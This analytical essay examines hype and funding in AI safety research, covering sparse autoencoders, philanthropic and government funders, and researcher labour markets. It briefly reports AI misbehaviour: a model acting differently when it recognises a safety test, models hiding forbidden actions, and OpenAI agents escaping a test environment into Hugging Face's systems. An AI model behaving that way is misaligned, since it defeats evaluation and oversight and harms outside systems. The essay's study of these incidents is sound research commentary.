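where *x̂* is the rebuilt activation. The first part penalises mistakes in rebuilding, and the second penalises using many entries at once, with λ setting how strongly. The hope is that each entry will stand for one concept that a person can name.

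Teams at Conjecture and Anthropic introduced sparse autoencoders for language models in 2023. The following year, Anthropic found a feature representing the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, amplified it, and briefly released a chatbot that talked mostly about the bridge. Google DeepMind then published a large free collection of sparse autoencoders trained on its open Gemma models, so newcomers no longer had to train their own. Like the biologists who joined the rush into cancer genes, these newcomers had a theory and techniques that fitted together.

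*The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, by agarriga, a researcher who lived through this period, attributes much of the method's popularity to Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who was charismatic and was mentoring many enthusiastic young people. Researchers kept making technical improvements, but the reconstructed activations still captured only about 80% of the variation in the originals. One paper found that the usual procedure, in which another language model describes each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary, worked about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones.

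In March 2025 Nanda's own team published a test that turned opinion against the method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders captured the concepts a model actually used, they should help with some practical task outside interpretability. They chose to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that used tricks to get past the model's safeguards. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which included tricks absent from the training examples.

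The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector that used a single autoencoder entry couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new tricks. Further training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe also did worse on activations that an autoencoder had rebuilt, so the autoencoders seemed to discard information the task needed.

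Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone was enough to change course. But other groups had reported similarly disappointing results when using sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or steer their behaviour, and convincing successes were rare. The team stopped most basic work on the method and guessed that the field was "somewhat over invested" in it. They still found the autoencoders useful for exploration. For example, the autoencoders had helped them discover that harmful and harmless examples in the training data were formatted differently, so a detector could have relied on formatting instead of harmfulness.

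One reader objected that the experiment mostly tested whether detectors work better when they depend on a few recognisable concepts, so its failure might count against interpretability in general more than against sparse autoencoders. agarriga admitted that the method had never helped in their own work, but thought researchers had overreacted.

This was hype in the ordinary sense, because researchers committed to a method before anyone had properly compared it with a simpler alternative. Mentors, free tools and a run of small, publishable improvements seem enough to explain it. Investors had little direct role, although the boom paid for the computing and many of the people. The correction came quickly, about a year and a half after the first papers, and the team that did most to spread the method published the best-known evidence against it.

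Meanwhile, people further from the research were becoming more hopeful. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him that interpretability was on the right track, and that he hoped for something like an MRI scanner for AI within five to ten years. Goodfire announced its $50 million that same month. In May *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, used DeepMind's decision to argue that the whole effort to reverse-engineer models rested on a flawed assumption. Amodei and the commentary both made claims about the prospects of a whole field, and one experiment in detecting harmful requests had little bearing on those claims.

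### Interpretability in late 2026

Google DeepMind's team went further that December. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that they had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models. They would instead choose practical safety problems that suited their skills and measure progress by experiment. Their favourite example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model tended to notice when it was undergoing a safety test, so its good behaviour in the tests proved little. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signs of that recognition, the model misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. Nanda and colleagues concluded that models had become far more interesting to study because researchers could now observe the problem in them.

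Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explained on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely. It now gives more attention to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new ways of describing how models think. Anthropic's models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

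These reasons are based on evidence, and the incidents are real. But both teams work for companies that release new models every few months, and a company preparing a release has an obvious use for research that produces results within 18 months. University groups offer a comparison because they have no release dates to meet. If they also moved from full reverse-engineering towards auditing and monitoring, at about the same time and without company money, the evidence would probably explain the change. If only company teams and their partners moved, their employers' needs would be the better explanation. The existing counts can't be used to tell which happened because they group all these kinds of work under "interpretability".

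New tools have also changed what the researchers can do. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They rewarded the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description had to carry information. The training did not directly reward honest or readable descriptions, so they checked important findings by other methods. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Kantamneni had earlier led one of the studies that found sparse autoencoders disappointing.

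Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, but as one tool among several. In June 2026 Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them valuable and presented a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. By October the series was reporting refinements to a newer technique, the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. In the same series, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) improved the lens further, building on someone else's improvement. Researchers were refining sparse autoencoders just as quickly in 2024, and the important question is again whether the refined tool beats simple alternatives on a task that matters.

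Some researchers now doubt the idea that made sparse autoencoders seem necessary. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread the early evidence for superposition. In 2019 he helped find the best-known example, a circuit in which an image model seemed to hide the concept of a car among neurons for dogs. He now thinks it showed ordinary generalisation and knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. From a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, taken separately) have one main job. An automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

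If Cammarata is right, hundreds of researchers spent two years building tools to separate things that were already separate. But he calls this a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on how strictly one defines "one job". He also works for Goodfire, which gains if models turn out to be easy to interpret. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) supports part of his argument. It tested individual neurons in open models as ready-made detectors of harmful text. The neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered model behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Neurons therefore look like a low-compute alternative to sparse autoencoders, but simple detectors trained on labelled data still have the advantage they had in 2025.

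Commercial interest followed quickly. In November, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about buying the company or working with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The number of papers on single neurons may well grow in 2027. Some of that growth would be justified, because the method needs no extra training and other groups can easily check the central claim. If the growth comes before those checks, the field will repeat what it did with sparse autoencoders.

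### What would separate hype from evidence

Sparse autoencoders offer the best chance to test whether researchers followed the evidence or each other, because the negative results date from March 2025. Someone could count the papers that use them each month before and after that date, allowing for the six months or so that a project takes. If researchers were following the evidence, new work should have fallen within a year or moved towards the uses that survived, such as exploring unexplained behaviour. If they were following each other, papers making small technical improvements should have kept appearing. The total of 657 interpretability preprints for 2025 is no help here, because the search terms included probing, the method that had outperformed the autoencoders.

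One could also take a random sample of a topic's papers from each year and record what share compare their method with the simplest available alternative. If that share rises as the topic grows, researchers are probably learning something, but if it falls, newcomers are more likely to be joining because the work is easy to publish. This test would work for human feedback, the Jacobian lens and sparse autoencoders, and it needs only the papers.

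Even perfect data of this kind would show only why researchers changed topics. Whether they chose the wrong ones depends on which of the standards for distortion one accepts. The data would also miss topics that almost nobody took up. Of the 2,328 papers in the conference count, three were on biorisk and two on AI welfare, and these may be the most informative figures in the count. The subjects may not suit machine-learning conferences, or researchers may have stayed away because no one offered them a tool, a dataset or a grant.

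## How funders shape the choice of problems

AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, accounts for only two papers in the conference count. The topic lost a major donor in 2024, when Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, stopped funding it. Two papers are too few to show whether the withdrawal mattered, but a topic this small can easily depend on one couple's preferences.

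### One donor's share

Good Ventures gives most of its money on the advice of Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025). Coefficient's staff find and investigate projects, but Good Ventures can refuse to fund whole categories of them. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd estimated in early 2025 that Good Ventures supplied more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and that the organisations it supported often got 80% of their funding from it.

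The sums have since grown several times over. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and training new people, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Grants for technical research, which are part of these totals, rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

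Other donors have grown too. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a platform where donors choose among public proposals, collects estimates for each funder.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
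| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

Philanthropic money is less concentrated than it was, with Coefficient's share of the listed money falling from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. These numbers are rough because some grants appear twice and the 2025 figure for Coefficient covers more kinds of work than Coefficient's own total of $351 million. Nearly half of the fall comes from the arrival of the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a large stake in OpenAI and by November had not published a list of its safety grants. Moskovitz also gives outside Coefficient, including about $29 million to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026.

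Coefficient's reasons for speeding up link its agenda to the AI boom. It cites rapid progress in AI, its leaders' shorter forecasts and "unprecedented revenue growth at frontier AI companies". It also expects a wave of new donations and wants safety organisations to be large enough to use them. Growing revenue is some evidence that AI systems can do useful work, so reacting to it isn't necessarily a response to hype. The expected donations are more exposed to hype because they depend on what investors will pay for shares in AI companies, and organisations are already hiring partly in anticipation of them.

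### The categories Good Ventures dropped

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that its leaders had spread themselves too thin, that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision, and that it did not reflect the value of the work.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of these sub-causes. Todd's reconstruction includes many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience, outreach to secondary-school pupils, and the rationality community, a network of people interested in careful reasoning whose institutions include the forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Todd separately listed work that Good Ventures was not funding, or was only partly funding, at the time. This included most agent foundations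 research, which Open Philanthropy judged not worth the cost, and many think tanks outside the United States that did not want to appear under American influence.

Moskovitz explained the decision in the comments under *An update from Good Ventures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He said each topic used up some of his energy, attention, political influence and tolerance for stress, which were "more finite than capital". He had cut areas where he felt little conviction and expected a lot of trouble. Research on digital minds, for example, could make people think safety researchers were worried about conscious machines like those in the *Terminator* films. He hoped other donors would take over the topics and the burdens that came with them.

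Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, objected that Good Ventures had blacklisted certain methods, associations and conclusions rather than narrowed its priorities. Lightcone had lost its funding even though it worked on AI safety, which remained a priority. He thought researchers in such an uncertain field needed to be able to follow arguments to embarrassing conclusions. In his experience, people who worked at Open Philanthropy had also become more cautious. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect but said he had not intended it.

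The effect on the dropped groups was larger than one would expect from the 5% figure. Todd guessed that the donors they could still approach held only about a quarter of the philanthropic money, and that they had to be 1.5 to 3 times as cost-effective as other groups to get a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Someone from the research group Rethink Priorities, answering the question *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* on the same forum, estimated that the group had lost significant funding for digital sentience. It had found some replacement funding but no long-term commitments. The extent of the political restrictions is less clear. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog, a member of Open Philanthropy's staff, wrote that Good Ventures was avoiding some right-of-centre policy advocacy, but that critics had greatly exaggerated the restriction.

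Good Ventures later reversed part of the decision. In October 2025 it reopened to proposals on digital minds and, case by case, to a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy and some work on humanity's long-term future. In 2026 Moskovitz joined Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as a funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported several of the dropped groups. He also contributed to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a grant programme Habryka had announced.

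Moskovitz said he believed that all the dropped areas were valuable in expectation, so by the expected-value standard his withdrawal was probably a mistake. But hype doesn't seem to have caused it. A wealthy donor in any field can tire of defending unpopular grants, and Moskovitz made his cuts while investment in AI was rising. The boom may have made odd-sounding projects politically riskier by making AI policy prominent, though his comments only slightly support that.

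### Too few people to give the money away

In late November 2025, Coefficient had three people investigating technical safety grants, so each was responsible for about $47 million that year. Grantmakers find projects, judge them and recommend them to donors, and estimates from early 2026 put the number working on AI safety worldwide at 30 to 60. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 post recruiting for Coefficient, a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that hire, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

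The shortage of specialists affects which problems get money as well as how much they get. Todd thought Open Philanthropy was underfunding technical non-profits such as FAR.AI partly because it had struggled to hire people who could assess them. By the end of 2025, after Coefficient's technical team had tripled, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* had announced commitments from Coefficient and several other funders. The importance of technical safety had not grown to match. A funder short of specialists also finds it easier to renew one large grant than to investigate ten small applicants, and Todd expected Open Philanthropy to miss new groups that needed less than $250,000.

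A commenter who had sometimes judged applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund doubted that the shortage of investigators was real. The commenter could name five organisations able to use another $10 million each, and the fund's temporary evaluators allocated millions of dollars after a month or two of part-time work. Coefficient's recruiter replied that some of these groups wanted money from other donors, that some could use more but not well enough to justify the cost, and that others were waiting in the queue. The shortage is therefore partly a matter of standards, since a funder with a lower bar would need fewer investigators.

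Coefficient's staff say the impact of each dollar stayed about the same while technical grants more than tripled. That suggests good projects had lacked funding, but the staff were judging their own choices, and there is no agreed way to measure how much a grant reduced the risk from AI.

Coefficient has responded by setting more of the agenda itself. Its staff identify a gap, outline an organisation that could fill it and look for a founder. They closed an open call for proposals to make time for this. The approach reverses the usual order in van Lente's cycle, in which researchers make a promise and funders turn it into requirements.

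Decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs approval from the investigator and one other person. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Its largest safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation that plans to use AI to automate much of the theoretical work on alignment. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that Coefficient will be its only funder at first, and that Resolution will give part of the money to other researchers it chooses.

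Deciding quickly has a drawback when experts disagree as often as the safety researchers in the *TASTE* experiment did before they talked. A $10 million decision by one investigator and one approver depends a good deal on their personal judgement, and another pair might well have chosen differently.

Small donors offer a partial alternative. In 2023, four people with budgets to give away on Manifund's platform provided $143,000 to start Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) reports that Timaeus later merged into Resolution. Manifund chose this example for fundraising and does not say how many of its early grants failed. Still, a small grant to a few people with an unusual idea influenced how a far larger grant would be spent.

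### What governments pay for

In November 2023, Britain set up its AI Safety Institute and the United States announced its own. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

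In Britain the technical work seems to have changed less than the institute's name. Five months after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund that has since grown to more than £27 million. The institute still tests whether new models can break into networks, and its researchers still publish on whether AI could automate alignment research. These are the same problems that worried people who used the word "safety", but a ministry can more easily defend work on them to voters as national security.

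The American institute changed more. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that it had removed references to AI safety and fairness from its agreement with outside researchers and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". After the renaming, CAISI became responsible for evaluating foreign AI systems as well as American ones, and that September it published a critical assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But it has kept much of the old technical agenda. It is working with the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on AI Forge, a programme that pays universities to study interpretability, control and robustness.

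Both governments moved away from fairness and towards security, but kept most of the topics that machine-learning researchers call safety. Researchers who study bias lost a possible sponsor. A better test of the change would compare, by topic, the projects that each institute approved and rejected before and after 2025.

Some public funding programmes also have corporate backers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business contribute to Britain's Alignment Project, alongside philanthropic donors. In October 2026 Nvidia promised British researchers computing power worth $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. The computing power is valuable to researchers who run large experiments but not to theorists who work by hand.

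### What companies and investors pay for

An AI developer has good reason to pay for research on faults that delay a release, embarrass the company or drive away customers. This includes much useful work, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, testing them before release and monitoring agents that handle clients' data. It has little reason to pay for research on how governments could verify compliance with an agreement to stop building larger models. Wei Dai's distinction between legible and illegible problems applies here too, since companies will mostly fund work on problems that their managers and customers can already see.

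Companies spend far more on their own safety staff than on outsiders. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading developers, announced a safety fund of more than $10 million. The fund named its latest grantees in December 2025 and now appears to be winding down. Coefficient committed about 35 times the fund's amount in a single month.

Some company grants are closely tied to the donor's business. In September 2026 Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, offered $5 million for research on topics such as misalignment and escape from test environments. Grantees can spend the money on experts from Mercor's own platform, and start-ups that sell training data can't apply. The OpenAI Foundation funds what it calls resilience, which includes defences against biological and computer attacks as well as research on model safety. Society needs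 better defences whether or not AI development slows down, but funding them also suits the foundation, because it doesn't threaten the value of its large stake in OpenAI.

Venture investors need a product that somebody will buy. Goodfire raised its $50 million on the prospect that companies would pay to understand and adjust their models, and firms that test AI systems for security holes can make a similar pitch. Nobody can build a business on a proof that a certain kind of system can't be made safe, even though such a proof might be very useful.

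That leaves philanthropy as the natural funder for work with no customers and no government support. But American private foundations can't support political campaigns and face tight limits on lobbying, and Good Ventures shows that even a very rich donor may tire of controversy. Advocacy for strict limits on AI therefore already had trouble finding money before any AI company's staff became donors.

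### What it costs to move a scientist

A funder can offer money for a neglected topic and still find that no good researchers want to work on it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measured how much money it takes to change that. The National Institutes of Health sometimes sets money aside for a stated topic and invites scientists to apply. Using records of these calls, Myers estimated how the size of the award and the distance between the topic and a scientist's past work affected the decision to apply, accounting for scientists' expectations about rival applicants. According to the American Council on Science and Health, Myers measured that distance by comparing the words in each call with the words in the scientist's earlier abstracts, in data from 2002 to 2009.

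Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes the main result from an early version of the paper. To move a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year. (If $1 million is the difference between the two awards, the original was worth about $330,000 a year.) The published abstract gives no dollar figure but still concludes that the costs of switching are large. It adds that targeted grants seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

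If the $1 million figure applied to AI safety, Coefficient's whole budget for 2025 would have paid for about 350 researchers to change topic slightly. The field seems to have grown more cheaply than that. By November 2026, BlueDot Impact, which trains people for safety work, had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, or about $7,200 each.

Myers studied established scientists, many of whom had laboratories, staff and equipment suited to their old topic. A graduate student has much less to give up. Moving between topics in machine learning may also be easier than moving between diseases, since someone who trains models to write code can use the same skills to train them to refuse dangerous requests. A medical researcher who ignored a targeted call could still apply for ordinary grants, while a safety group that depends on Coefficient for 80% of its budget has few other funders to turn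 to.

High salaries, however, raise the cost of redirecting researchers. An experienced machine-learning engineer may have to turn down an offer from an AI company that no medical school could match, and Coefficient now encourages the groups it funds to raise their pay for this reason. Redirecting a senior AI researcher could therefore cost more than Myers found, even though beginners are cheap. A funder in a hurry will get more people for its money by recruiting newcomers than by persuading established researchers to change topic, and will have the most influence over people with the least experience to question its choices.

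### Money from AI company staff

The dispute over independence grew in 2026 because Anthropic's seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of its employees had made pledges too. Critics expect these donors to favour technical research, which Anthropic also values, over campaigns for a halt to AI development. They also worry that organisations that inspect AI companies will come to rely on money from people who own shares in those companies.

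Critics note that Anthropic's staff share an employer, a circle of friends and often the same advisers on giving. They argue that groups that found fault with Anthropic's basic strategy could therefore end up with less funding, even if nobody gave orders and each donor sincerely chose the best project. They point to medicine, where courses that drug companies fund for doctors have tended to favour those companies' products.

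One critic proposed a test. If the argument is right, money from Anthropic shares should make up more than 40% of safety non-profits' funding within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI should grow more slowly than the rest. In September 2026 Coefficient still didn't know how much of the expected money would arrive, or when, so the critics' main evidence was an analogy.

An incident in July 2026 made the worry about evaluators more concrete. OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which develops ways to control them. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* notes that Redwood's grant came from Coefficient, whose money comes mostly from a Facebook fortune, but that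 the next large wave of donations would come from shares in the companies being inspected.

Defenders reply that new donors will make the field less dependent on Good Ventures. Individuals can also pay for lobbying that a foundation can't fund, so company staff could in principle make up for the shortage of advocacy. In Asterisk's debate *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected well under half of the new money to follow the advice of existing organisations like Coefficient. The more recent donors do differ. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) reports that a coalition of ten foundations will spend the money over five years.

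When Coefficient invests in a for-profit AI safety company, by default it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in a company its policy grants might affect.

The older donors had closer ties to AI companies than the dispute implies. Anthropic announced in 2021 that Tallinn had led its first large funding round and that the other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the foundation now called Macroscopic. All four now fund AI safety. Yet Tallinn's stated priorities as a donor include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, any of which could cost Anthropic money. So an investor can support restrictions on a company he partly owns, although Tallinn was rich before Anthropic existed and had less to lose than an employee whose whole fortune is in its shares.

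Some donors with no connection to Anthropic's payroll also resist confrontational advocacy. In 2026 the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds said it did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI, and it declined to process some applications that its evaluators had favoured. The critics are probably right that money from Anthropic staff will lean towards technical research. But existing funding already leans that way, so the test should be whether advocacy's share falls from its present low level.

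The concern about evaluators is stronger, and new donors would address only part of it. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Even if a donor with no AI shares had paid for all their work, OpenAI would still have decided whom to let in.

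## Where safety researchers go and why

Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical safety grants between 2024 and 2025, but the number of technical safety researchers has been growing by only about 26% a year, on the fullest available count. Donors can commit money in days, while researchers may need years of training. Researchers also usually choose a subject based on the jobs and grants available when they start training, which may be gone by the time they finish.

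### Why people arrive after the money

Economists have studied this delay most closely among engineers. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, analysed the American market from 1948 to 1972. In the cobweb model, students decide whether to enrol based on current salaries. When there is a shortage of engineers, pay rises and more students enrol. They graduate at about the same time some years later, pay falls, and enrolment drops until there is another shortage. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* explains that the model is named after the shape these swings trace on a supply and demand diagram.

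Suppose a field has 100 posts and 100 researchers, and nobody leaves. Training takes two years. Each year, the number of people who start training is half the number of vacancies. The number of posts doubles in year 1 and halves in year 4.

| Year | Posts | Trained researchers | Gap | People starting training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 too few | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 100 too few | 50 |
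| 3 | 200 | 150 | 50 too few | 25 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 100 too many | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 225 | 125 too many | 0 |

Every student responded to real vacancies, yet by year 5 there are 225 researchers for 100 posts. Even if there had still been 200 posts, the field would have had 25 too many researchers, because students ignored those already in training. If a tenth of the researchers then leave each year and nobody replaces them, only 97 remain after eight years, and a new shortage begins with nobody in training to fill it.

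Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, doubted that students look only at current wages, as the cobweb model assumes. In their model, students compare what they expect to earn in engineering with what they could earn elsewhere, and consider how many engineers they will compete with when they graduate. A large class this year therefore deters some of next year's applicants. Ryoo and Rosen tried several versions, including one with the cobweb assumption. According to the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, which discusses an early version of the work, they concluded that students look ahead, so enrolment should swing less than the cobweb model implies. Enrolment was still very sensitive to career prospects.

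If the students in the example subtracted people already in training from the vacancies, 50 would start in year 1, 25 in year 2 and about 12 in year 3. The field would never exceed 200 researchers, but after the cut it would still have about 188 for 100 posts. Looking ahead keeps students from overfilling the field, but it can't protect them from a cut that nobody foresaw. In *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions*, a study of Canadian scientists and engineers, Majumdar and Shimmotsu (2006) found that even with perfectly sensible students, the number of science graduates rises after a one-time boost to research spending, then falls below its normal level and stays there for a long time.

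Ryoo and Rosen concluded that it is a mistake for governments to subsidise technical talent ahead of demand unless officials know more about the future market than students do. Safety funders are doing something similar when they pay for training in expectation of new donations. Their best defence is that they do know more, since a funder as large as Coefficient determines much of the demand itself. But neither Coefficient nor the students know what AI companies' shares will be worth in three years.

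### What a doubled budget did to young biologists

Between 1998 and 2003, the American government raised the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) from about $14 billion to $27 billion, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising cost of research. It then froze the budget, and by 2007 the NIH could buy about 11% less research than in 2004.

In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and another economist, John Van Reenen (2009), used the NIH as a warning to other sciences that wanted a similar surge in funding. They compared research with a growing company that orders many machines at once and then, when it has enough, hardly any, so its orders swing much more than its sales. In biology, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, who have doctorates but only temporary jobs, do most of the hands-on work. Laboratories hired them quickly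 when the money came and had little to offer them when it stopped.

Students behaved much as the cobweb model predicts. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that when biomedical scientists' relative pay rose by 1%, enrolment in graduate programmes rose by about 3.4% at the same time. Each extra student place the NIH funded added about one student that year. Doctorates typically took more than five years, so a wave of new graduates reached the job market just as funding stalled. From 2006, new doctorates generally outpaced the growth in related jobs, and people spent longer in temporary posts.

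This seems to contradict Ryoo and Rosen, but the engineers they studied mostly needed only a first degree and went to work in industry. The National Academies chapter points out that a research grant can create demand for graduate students that is unrelated to demand for people with doctorates. A laboratory head with a new grant needs someone to run experiments now, and students can easily take the offer of a paid place as a sign of good job prospects.

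Competition for money also got worse in a way that surprised the NIH. From 2003 to 2006 it cut the number of new awards by 20% but received more applications, because scientists submitted several proposals in the hope of winning one. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest in their shorter account, *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology, that this may push researchers away from big questions and towards manageable, fashionable topics. They do not measure this effect, but one would expect it from Fujimura's account of doable problems.

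The doubling can't be blamed for all of young biologists' troubles. The average age at which scientists first won the main NIH grant rose from about 37 in the mid-1980s to nearly 43 in 2005, a trend that began long before 1998. The extra money did not reverse it. Ten years after the doubling, according to Pacific Standard's *How We're Unintentionally Defunding the National Institutes of Health*, applicants' success rates were at historic lows and the share of laboratories led by young scientists had fallen to nearly half its 1998 level. Publications from American biomedical laboratories kept rising at about their old pace, with no obvious surge, although nobody can know how fast they would have risen if funding had grown more slowly.

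Freeman and Van Reenen recommend smaller, steadier increases in spending. They also propose adding a little to each grant so that universities can build a reserve to support researchers when spending levels off. Reserves would also suit safety non-profits, which could build them most easily while donations are growing.

AI safety can adjust faster than biology because it recruits people who already have most of the skills. American engineering gained a similar shortcut when the government expanded temporary visas for skilled immigrants in 1990. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) estimates that immigration cut the delay in the engineering labor market's adjustment to a year at most, which made its cycles shorter and its swings in pay smaller.

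People who can teach newcomers to do safety research are harder to bring in from outside. MATS, the best-known training programme for safety researchers, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 round and made about 120 offers. It says it places that many fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. On those numbers, plenty of people want to join the field, but it probably lacks experienced researchers with time to supervise them, and more funding can't produce those researchers in 12 weeks. MATS is nevertheless expanding, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a move to three rounds a year.

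### What companies offer

Pay is the most obvious attraction of an AI company. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives rough pay estimates for AI researchers in general, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* advertises a fellowship that shows what a newcomer to safety research can expect to earn.

| Position | Pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MATS fellow | $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing and meals | The programme's published terms |
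| American postdoctoral researcher | About $50,000 a year | Epoch AI, from official survey data |
| Mid-level engineer or researcher at Anthropic | About $550,000 a year | One online commenter's figure for offers in late 2025 |
| Most researchers at leading AI companies | About $1 million a year | Epoch AI, from a website that collects pay data on OpenAI staff |
| The most sought-after researchers | More than $30 million a year | Epoch AI, from news reports |

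Only the figures for fellows and postdoctoral researchers come from official records. None of the company figures is specific to safety staff, and companies may pay them less than other employees. Even if a safety researcher earned half the commenter's number, that would still be five times a postdoctoral salary.

Epoch AI argues that small differences in ability can produce such gaps in pay. One researcher's improvement to a model reaches all its users, and companies can't replace one excellent researcher with several good ones because they have limited computing power. If a company can run ten large experiments at a time, an outstanding researcher might learn something from three of them, while very good ones would all learn from the same two. Competition between companies then drives up pay for the best researchers. This reasoning applies to safety researchers only as far as their work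 helps to sell or protect a product.

For researchers who want to study the strongest systems, access may matter as much as salary. Anthropic's researchers could suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signs that it was being tested because they had access to the model's internals. Outsiders can usually only send such a model questions and read its replies. MATS gives its fellows $12,000 each for computing, which is enough to experiment on small open models but not to train anything like a commercial one. A company job doesn't guarantee computing power, and members of OpenAI's Superalignment team had trouble getting it.

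### One philosopher's reasons

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out both sides of this choice in unusual detail. Joe Carlsmith had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), where he came to lead a team that examined the beliefs behind its AI spending. In November 2025 he was about to join Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how the model should behave.

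Carlsmith thought the work was important and suited his background. After years of writing about advanced AI from a distance, he also wanted to see how a leading company made decisions and to work with the people most likely to put alignment methods into practice. He was not sure he was right, and one objection he took seriously was that the greatest danger comes from models that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much.

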